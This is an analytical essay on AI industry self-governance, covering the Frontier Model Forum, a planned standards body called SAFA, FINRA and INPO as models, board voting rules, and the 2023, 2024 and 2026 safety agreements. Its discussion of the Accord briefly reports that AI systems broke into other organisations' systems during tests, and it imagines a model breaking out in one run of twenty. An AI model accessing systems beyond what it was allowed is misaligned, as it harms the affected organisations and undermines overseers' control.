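A member gives up the least by letting the body speak for it. If the body publishes a position on outside testing, though, readers will assume that every member agrees, and one that disagrees has to say so in public. Sharing information is harder to undo, because rivals will still know about a security flaw even if the developer that reported it leaves the body the next day. A company that agrees to be bound by votes may have to follow decisions it opposed. If the body can also examine a model and declare it unsafe, the company has given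 up the power to judge its own conduct, and an unfavorable finding could stop a product launch.

A company can give the body some of these powers and keep others. For example, it might share incident reports but do its own testing. Antitrust law still applies, because competitors that act through an industry body are acting together.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

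In their founding announcement, the four companies limited membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Few companies are ahead of every existing model at any given time, so almost none would qualify if the definition were applied literally. The existing members therefore have a lot of discretion over whom to admit.

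The member companies fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, joined from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, in October 2023. That month the founders and several philanthropic donors put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. The founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but advisers can't outvote the companies.

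In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to tamper with a model; and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether members are required to report problems or can choose whether to.

Rivals use the Forum to exchange sensitive information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through it about "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model, against the owner's terms of service. The companies were trying to stop Chinese competitors from doing this, and all three stood to gain commercially.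 Their cooperation is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would report a dangerous flaw in its own model, which might embarrass it in front of its competitors.

The Forum cannot bind a member to a safety measure. Its public documents describe no power to inspect a company, fine it or delay a release, and members are free to ignore its technical reports. The information-sharing agreement may create contractual duties, such as keeping a rival's report confidential, but those would bind members only because they signed it. The Forum's strongest sanction is presumably expulsion, which would deprive a company of some prestige and of access to the other members' reports.

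### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

By the summer of 2026 several developers wanted a body with more authority, partly because the US government had started to interfere with their releases. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, which the company temporarily disabled. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit its next model to government-vetted partners at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

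Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, had already proposed a supervised industry regulator in April, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules in June, and Google adopted the FINRA structure. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* describes Google's proposed body as funded by industry, supervised by a federal agency, and governed jointly by independent and industry representatives.

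On 14 July Hassabis proposed a similar body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would initially design the tests in consultation with the developers, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent and the body to be running before the end of the year.

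Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box among the supporters of Hassabis's proposal. Altman and Musk also praised it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Amodei wanted more government control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favoured a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power from its first day to block a release.

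Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). People familiar with the plan said it would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC and gave both AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting standards. Trump had not yet reviewed it.

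The plan then ran into opposition. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, citing Politico, reports that Zuckerberg and Trump discussed it by telephone during the week of 17 August. One official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said that Trump had made the call, and that Zuckerberg had asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He preferred something like the film industry's voluntary ratings and said that Musk supported this, which would mean that Musk had backed two quite different bodies within about a month.

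*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same events, says that opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled the order, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Both articles relay a single report by The Information, which relied on unnamed sources, so they don't corroborate each other. If the administration was already divided, it might have dropped the order without pressure from the two executives.

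On 9 September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) still called for mandatory national safety rules. Six days later, the company confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. These positions are compatible if the private body is meant to fill the gap until Congress acts. But a company could also use the body to argue that a law is no longer necessary, and nothing the three companies had published by then would prevent this.

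### What SAFA would do

According to 李, who relays The Information's report of 24 September, the three companies' planned body, SAFA, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Certification could matter a great deal under the Accord because its signatories promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but did not agree on who qualifies.

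The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were unlikely to face the first round of assessments, but SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough.

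The group had discussed several candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the group had not yet formally approached some of the candidates.

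Experts without ties to the companies would be hard to find, as two possible scientific advisers show. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI, so she might help decide whether her own organisation could be certified. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the three founding companies. SAFA could ask them to stay out of particular decisions, but it would then lose some of the most knowledgeable people where it needed them most.

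One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The developers already had the Forum, and OpenAI was also supporting Appia, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents as a way to create a common technical language for assessments. One advantage of a new body may be that its three founders don't need the agreement of Meta, a Forum member whose chief executive had rejected industry-wide coordination.

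SAFA is best treated as a plan, because there was still no confirmed launch in early December 2026. OpenAI has made the clearest statement of any of the companies. On 15 September it confirmed the work on a standards body, but not SAFA's name, powers or opening date. The target of late 2026 or early 2027 comes from The Information's unnamed sources.

### FINRA and INPO

The founders modeled SAFA on FINRA, but without a public supervisor SAFA would be more like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

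| Body | Who chooses the board | Who pays | Strongest sanction | Government power behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA | Member firms elect most industry governors. The board appoints the public ones | More than 3,000 member firms | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC can change its rules and hears appeals |
| INPO | The nuclear operators | The nuclear operators | A poor rating, with pressure from peers and insurers | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or close a plant |
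| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its member companies | Probably expulsion | None |
| SAFA, as planned | Unknown | Presumably its founders | Unknown | None |

Firms that deal with the public as brokers generally have to join FINRA, and its rules bind them with the force of law. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on its board. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules, which gives brokers a reason to write rules the SEC will accept.

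Courts have limited the government's power to delegate punishment to private bodies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could bar a company from releasing models would probably need similar government review.

INPO has no such legal authority. Its teams visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it, and the chief executives hear each other's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Because the grades are confidential, operators can be franker with the inspectors, but the public can't see the process and has to trust it.

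Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO relied on the public regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and within months the company's chairman and president were leaving. Peer criticism had much more influence once the owner needed permission to restart the plant.

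SAFA would have neither a regulator like that nor an insurer that raises premiums after a bad report. It could publish failed tests, but only if its founders agreed to let it embarrass them. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from developers that follow approved standards. That would give an industry body some influence without a new law, at least over companies that want government contracts.

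FINRA is also an awkward template for testing AI models before release. The Next Web, citing Politico, notes that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas the AI body would exist largely to assess new models. FINRA mainly examines how firms behave. An AI body that copied this approach might spend less time testing finished models and more time checking whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks.

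### The Chinese alliance's commitments

Chinese developers reached a common position through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese companies and research institutes. In December 2024 the alliance published AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety work and support research on the risks of advanced AI.

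The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, so the developers signed a text from an organisation with close links to the state. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are trying to build a private body after a public plan stalled. Each company adopts the alliance's text for itself, so the alliance can get many signatures without first deciding how many votes each company gets.

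The commitments are voluntary, but Chinese companies must submit public chatbots to a security assessment under rules from 2023. A company that needs a regulator's approval may find it unwise to refuse a text that a state institute helped to organise, which would make its signature weaker evidence of what it wanted. The published text also doesn't show which company asked for what, so outsiders can't tell whether the 17 companies negotiated it or just accepted it.

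### Voting rules on a board of nine

Suppose a new standards body has nine board members, each with one vote. Three come from the founding companies, two from other developers and four from the public. All nine vote on a proposal to make outside tests longer.

| Rule | Votes needed | Can the five developers pass it alone? | Can the four public members block it? | Can the three founders block it? |
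| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Two-thirds | 6 | No, they need one public member | Yes | Only with one more vote |
| Unanimity | 9 | No | Yes, any one of them can | Yes, any one of them can |

Under a simple majority, the five industry members can outvote the four public members whenever they agree, but the three founders can't do so alone. If the founders, the other developers and the public members each vote as a group, any two groups have a majority of the nine votes, because 3 + 2 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 4 = 6. The two other developers then have as much influence as the four public members.

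Under the two-thirds rule, the five developers together are one vote short, so they cannot pass a proposal without at least one public member. Either the three founders or the other two developers can pass one with the support of all four public members. But any four members can block a proposal, so the founders need to persuade only one other person to stop a stricter test. Unanimity protects every company from rules it dislikes, but it also lets the most reluctant member decide how quickly the group adopts new ones.

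The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. If developers may release a model unless the board objects, four members can block an objection, but if a model needs the board's approval, the same four can block its release. A company considering whether to join should therefore ask what happens when a vote fails, as well as how many votes a decision needs.

Thomas proposes that a new independent governor should need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. On the invented board, the founders hold three of the five industry seats, so together they could reject any candidate for an independent seat they considered too strict. Thomas would reduce this risk by having all member developers elect the industry governors once there are enough members, instead of giving each founder a permanent seat.

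Thomas also wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. On a nine-seat board, that means six independent governors and three from industry. The independent governors could pass any rule without a developer's support, even with the two-thirds requirement. Companies might be reluctant to join such a body voluntarily, but his plan would make membership compulsory by law.

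### Smaller and open-weight developers

Critics fear that the largest companies will use a standards body to keep others out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He had also objected to an antitrust waiver. Nolan reported that smaller developers had already complained about the government's unpublished rules.

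A $5 million assessment takes 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. A large company might therefore support an expensive test partly because its smaller rivals can't afford it.

Hassabis responds to the complaint about cost by proposing to exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Thomas adds that taking part costs little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model. He would start with models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), a level that only a handful of models had reached. He would also fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that developers would pay roughly in proportion to their use. These are good answers as long as the threshold stays high and customers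 don't start to demand a certificate from every developer.

They don't fully answer Gomez, who also asks who gets to take part. A startup that is exempt today may cross the threshold in two years and face rules that its competitors wrote without it. Setting the threshold is a commercial decision, because it determines who pays and, in a membership body, who votes. For that reason, Thomas would leave it to the public supervisor. Under the reported plan, SAFA would set its own criteria for which models to assess and would have no supervisor.

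Open-weight developers would find it much harder to meet a standard that requires them to fix dangerous flaws after release, because they can't withdraw every downloaded copy of a model or install a new safeguard on each one. Such a standard might be written in good faith, since the difference in risk is real, but critics can still call it biased. The industry body would have to show that it had considered other safeguards, such as longer testing before release.

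Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board. Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open-weight models from the body's governance and have the supervisor write their rules. The public would pay for tests to keep costs down. His arrangement requires a supervisor, so SAFA couldn't adopt it as planned.

A seat on the board might not protect these developers much either. If a startup and an open-weight company held the invented board's two other developer seats, they could decide a simple-majority vote when the founders and the public members disagreed. But when those two groups agreed, their seven votes would be enough under either a simple majority or the two-thirds rule.

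## How the agreements of 2023, 2024 and 2026 were negotiated

For the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Accord, a government announced a text and each company decided for itself whether to accept it, without a vote among developers. The result therefore depended on who wrote the first draft, who saw it early enough to object, and how long they had. Officials published the final texts of the two older agreements but no drafts. For the Accord, people who knew about the talks spoke to reporters within a day.

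### The White House commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July President Biden announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

It is unclear whether officials or companies wrote the first draft. The White House announced that it had "secured" the commitments, which suggests that officials pressed the companies to accept a text, but a government might use the same word for a text that the companies had largely written. Mustafa Suleyman, then Inflection's chief executive, said in an interview that such fierce competitors wouldn't have come together under other circumstances, which suggests that they needed someone to convene them, whoever wrote the draft. The White House also said that it had consulted 20 other governments, including those of Britain,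 India and Kenya.

The companies made eight promises:

1. Test models before release, using both their own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other.
3. Protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft.
4. Make it easier for outsiders to report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what their models can and can't do.
7. Research the harms that AI might do to society.
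8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

OpenAI had already hired outsiders to test GPT-4 and published a report on the model's limits that March, so parts of the list required little new work from the company. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market, so no existing product had to change.

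The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They didn't specify whose regulations, so a company could now argue that the EU's AI Act has ended its promise, and a critic could reply that only an American law would do so.

The text set a minimum, so a company that wanted to do more didn't have to persuade its rivals. Microsoft announced extra commitments the same day, including support for a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

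Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened them, according to the official fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* calls the September text the second agreement the administration negotiated with developers, but says many of its commitments resemble the earlier ones. For example, the clause on marking AI-generated content is nearly identical in the July text and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023).

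The September text did change the scope, to cover models more powerful than the best one each company had itself produced. The July wording would have required almost nothing of Salesforce and Palantir, which were unlikely to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. The newcomers thus got terms that fitted their business but had no visible influence on the eight promises. Apple joined in July 2024, after a year in which it could see whether the promises caused the other signatories any trouble.

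### Seoul, May 2024

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Beforehand, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued its own guide to what these might contain. The guide suggested that companies decide in advance which levels of risk would require extra precautions. Anthropic had built its Responsible Scaling Policy around the same idea that September. The drafts of the Seoul text aren't public, but its central idea had appeared in a company policy and a government guide more than six months earlier.

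South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit and announced sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and nine American companies. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not join, although both accepted the Chinese alliance's commitments that December.

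Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, presented safety as a condition of economic success. She said AI's full potential depended on being able "to grip the risks" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This made the agreement easier to offer to governments and companies mainly interested in growth.

ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that the signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training. Each company would set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

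Several news outlets reported this as a promise to switch off dangerous AI. Campus Technology wrote that the companies would "pull the plug" on technologies "deemed too dangerous", but each company decides for itself what is too dangerous. The text recommends input from trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto.

The governments had several likely reasons for leaving the thresholds to the companies. One, noted in the text, was that the science was still developing. In 2024 nobody could reliably translate a model's score on a biology test into the probability that someone would use the model to make a weapon. A common threshold would also have required companies from six countries, and probably their governments, to agree on how much risk was too much. The hosts didn't have time for that before the summit.

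The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds before the Paris summit, but the summit produced none. China didn't join their statement, even though Zhipu, a Chinese company, had signed the companies' text.

### The Accord, September 2026

Gold first reported the Accord's origins for the news site Semafor the day after the signing. Owen Dahlkamp and Gabby Miller reported them for Politico a few hours later. Stan (2026) compares the two accounts in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold had one source, and two others confirmed the story. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting. Some may have spoken to both outlets, so the two accounts draw on between five and eight unnamed people.

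Accounts agree on the sequence of events. NDTV reports that Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and that the two discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the big AI companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang gathered support for it.

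Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, but two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Stan doesn't report which words Huang and the officials changed or which executives received the draft. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Nobody involved has confirmed the story on the record, and people close to Zuckerberg might have wanted him to get the credit. His public remark that this was "an accord that the whole industry could come to" is consistent with the story.

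The finished text has fewer than 400 words. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* reports that the line under the president's signature read "Unites States", which suggests that there was little time to proofread it. Each company accepted four layers of control. The first is internal controls, which must, among other things, ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The second and third are an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator, which each check that these controls are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent board committee, which makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

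The clause about hacking responds to recent events. According to CNA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

The last three layers exist to check the first, but the Accord sets no standard for the first. If a company's only control were a filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests, and it caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly said that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", as quoted in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The Seoul signatories at least had to publish a threshold at which they would stop, whereas the Accord contains no promise to stop anything.

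Another clause commits the companies to hold regular meetings, where they are to agree on standards and good practice for making their AI safer (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The companies could use these meetings to agree on a common method of testing, which Business Standard points out the Accord lacks. But the clause doesn't specify how often they meet, who chairs the meetings or what happens if they disagree.

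Six of the more than 30 people at the table signed. Hindustan Times lists Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among the guests who didn't. The text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, which may explain why Palantir, mainly a data-analysis company, didn't sign. That doesn't explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't, because both train their own models and had signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company's reason for not signing is on record.

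### What the first draft is worth

A simple model of bargaining shows why it can matter who writes the first draft. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of bargaining in 1978. Suppose three developers, E, F and G, must agree unanimously on a number of days for outside testing, or there will be no testing. E prefers 30 days, F 20 and G 8, and each likes a figure less the further it is from its favourite. One company writes a draft, and the others can only accept or refuse it.

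A company whose favourite is *x* days prefers any figure between 0 and 2*x* to no agreement, because every figure in that range is closer to *x* than 0 is. G will therefore accept anything below 16 days. If E writes the draft, it proposes 15, the most it can get. If G writes the draft, it proposes 8, and E and F accept because they prefer 8 days to none.

Now suppose that the embarrassment of refusing in public, perhaps at a White House lunch, would be as bad for G as moving the figure another six days from the number G prefers. G will then accept any figure below 22 days.

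| Who writes the draft | Result if refusing costs G nothing | Result if refusing embarrasses G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E (wants 30 days) | 15 days | 21 days |
| F (wants 20 days) | 15 days | 20 days |
| G (wants 8 days) | 8 days | 8 days |

The company that wants the weakest rules gains the most from writing the draft, because companies that want stricter rules usually still prefer a weak agreement to none. They have a reason to refuse a weak agreement only if they expect it to delay stricter rules, such as a law. The drafter's advantage also shrinks if the others have time to propose amendments. Mediators often write the draft themselves so that neither side gains this advantage. At Camp David in 1978, for instance, American officials wrote the text for Egypt and Israel and revised it repeatedly as each side criticised it.

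Zuckerberg's position in September was close to G's. He had wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products, and the Accord begins with the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". He had also reportedly opposed the regulator that the White House considered that summer, and the Accord does not create one. Dario Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators, capability checkpoints and limits on the pace of progress. The Accord provides only for an outside auditor or evaluator and sets no minimum level of access.

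This fits the model, but another drafter might have produced the same text. Trump had rejected calls to slow AI down, and his adviser David Sacks wanted a voluntary arrangement, so Amodei could hardly have persuaded them to accept speed limits even if he had written the first version. Officials also had some influence on the wording. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, citing Politico, reports that direct conversations between Trump and technology executives had become an informal but decisive part of White House policymaking. Zuckerberg's access to the president may therefore have mattered as much as his draft.

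He also did not get everything he wanted. The clause on regular meetings commits Meta to a form of the coordination he had rejected two weeks earlier. He may have offered the clause to win over Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were already planning SAFA. Alternatively, Huang or an official may have added it.

### What each procedure favoured

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
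| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | Unknown. The White House ran the talks | Unknown. A British guide already contained the main idea | Zuckerberg, according to unnamed sources |
| Who saw the terms before the announcement | The first seven companies. The White House also consulted 20 governments | The hosts and the signatories, at least | Other executives, and probably some officials |
| Time available | 11 weeks from the May meeting | At most the six and a half months between summits | About a week |
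| Known changes | A different scope for the September group | None published | Huang and officials had some influence, but the details are unknown |
| Signatories | 7, then 15, then 16 | 16, then 20 | 6 |
| Notable absences | Apple until 2024, and xAI | Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek | Microsoft and Amazon |

The 2023 procedure favoured the companies that the White House invited first. They took part in the talks that produced the eight promises, which later signatories accepted largely unchanged. The procedure also produced fairly specific wording in places, such as the clause on marking AI-generated content, perhaps because a small group had 11 weeks to work on it.

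The two governments that hosted the Seoul talks favoured broad participation, and they could bring in companies that the White House might have struggled to attract, including Chinese ones. But they left the hardest decision, where to set the threshold, to each company. Publishing the thresholds still has some value, because it lets outsiders criticise and compare them.

The Accord was agreed quickly and its drafter had a strong position, since a week is enough time to approve a page of principles but not to negotiate an auditor's access to unreleased models. The six companies could move quickly partly because they were promising little new. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that they were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

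None of the three agreements set duties as precise as those in the EU Code, which independent drafters took most of a year to write. That precision reduced participation, since Meta refused the Code entirely and xAI accepted only one chapter.

### How vague wording lets companies agree

Suppose developers E, F and G can't agree on a minimum number of days for outside testing, so they promise "adequate time" instead. E tests for 30 days, F for 20 and G for 8. All three can sign because each is promising only what it already wanted to do. The promise doesn't make any of them test for longer, although it may make it harder for G to cut its tests to one day.

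Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. In 1967 the United Nations Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text didn't specify whether this meant all the territories. Governments that disagreed about that voted for the resolution together, and they have argued about its meaning ever since.

The value of a vague promise depends on who can interpret it later. G has taken a real risk by signing if a regulator can decide that "adequate" means at least 20 days, but has risked little more than criticism if each company interprets the word for itself. One clause from each agreement illustrates this.

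**Marking AI-generated content (2023).** The companies promised to develop "robust" ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, using watermarks, records of a file's origin, or both. Google was developing an invisible watermark embedded in the image. Adobe had spent years promoting a record attached to the file, which is easier to remove than an embedded watermark. Because the clause allowed either method, Google could sign in July and Adobe in September without changing its plans. The clause exempted the default voices of AI assistants and required a mark to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. It had no deadline and covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its marking method, so a slow company could go on releasing unmarked images without clearly breaking its commitment.

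**Risk thresholds (2024).** Anthropic and Meta both published frameworks with thresholds for biological weapons, but set them differently. Anthropic's 2025 framework required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such a weapon. Meta's most serious category that year applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's threshold might not apply, while Anthropic's still could. Both companies could claim to have kept their Seoul promises, but they probably couldn't both have signed a text that chose one of these thresholds.

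**Regular meetings (2026).** The companies promised to establish standards together but did not promise to adopt them. Anthropic could treat the meetings as a first step towards the common standards in Amodei's plan, and Meta could treat them as a place to exchange advice. The signatories' remarks that day suggest they had different arrangements in mind. According to CNA, Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", although under the text, independent outsiders do the grading. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

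The Accord also left room for disagreement about what should come next. It ends by saying that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this a vague reference that keeps tougher federal rules possible. Amodei, who wanted a law, stressed that the Accord was only a start. Sacks, who wanted to avoid one, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Neither had to object to the wording about future law.

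Nobody has the authority to settle what the Accord means, so its meaning can shift whenever the parties restate it. When officials and the six companies set their first deadlines on 3 December, the White House described the aim as ensuring that models don't access systems in "unexpected ways", according to CNA, where the original word was "unintended". The two words differ if, for example, a company's tests show that a model breaks out in one run out of twenty, because the company then has reason to expect later break-outs even though it doesn't intend them.

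## Who can hold a company to account without voters

Voters can remove a government that breaks its promises, but they don't choose the executives who run AI companies, so someone else has to hold those companies to the agreements they signed. A company is accountable to someone who can demand an explanation from it and impose a consequence. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out an influential version of this idea in 2007. It leads to three questions about any group that might hold a company to account: what information it gets, whether it can demand reasons, and what it can do if the reasons are bad.

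| Group | Gets information? | Can demand reasons? | Can impose a consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Yes, though mostly through management | Yes | Yes. It can dismiss executives, unless a founder controls its seats |
| Shareholders | Company filings, and some internal records on request | Weakly, at annual meetings | They can sell, sue or vote, but founders outvote them at several companies |
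| Regulators | Yes, by compulsory demand | Yes, including testimony | Yes, if a law applies. None under the Accord itself |
| Courts | Only in a case that someone brings | Yes | Yes |
| Employees | A lot, depending on their team | Informally | They can resign or speak out, at some personal risk |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever their contract allows | They can ask | They can publish criticism or leave |
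| Customers | Published reports and marketing | Large ones can, before they buy | They can switch, or sue if the company misled them |
| Affected public | Published reports and the press | No | Only through officials, or by suing after an injury |

Boards do well on all three tests, but they are part of the company. Regulators do best among outsiders, if a law covers the conduct. Evaluators may know more about a model than any regulator but still be unable to stop its release. METR's staff inside Anthropic, for example, can publish their findings but need someone else to act on them.

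The affected public includes people who have never used an AI product. They have no subscription to cancel, and a court will usually hear them only after they have been hurt.

### The Accord's first deadlines

Officials from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, follow up on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, its members met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates. CNA (2026) reports the terms from the White House's statement.

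| Deadline | What each company should have done | Strength of the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for implementing internal controls | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Had an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

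Awkwardly, each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but it would then be judging its own advice. The Accord's wording is weakest on the board committee, the one step that most of the people who signed it couldn't take by themselves.

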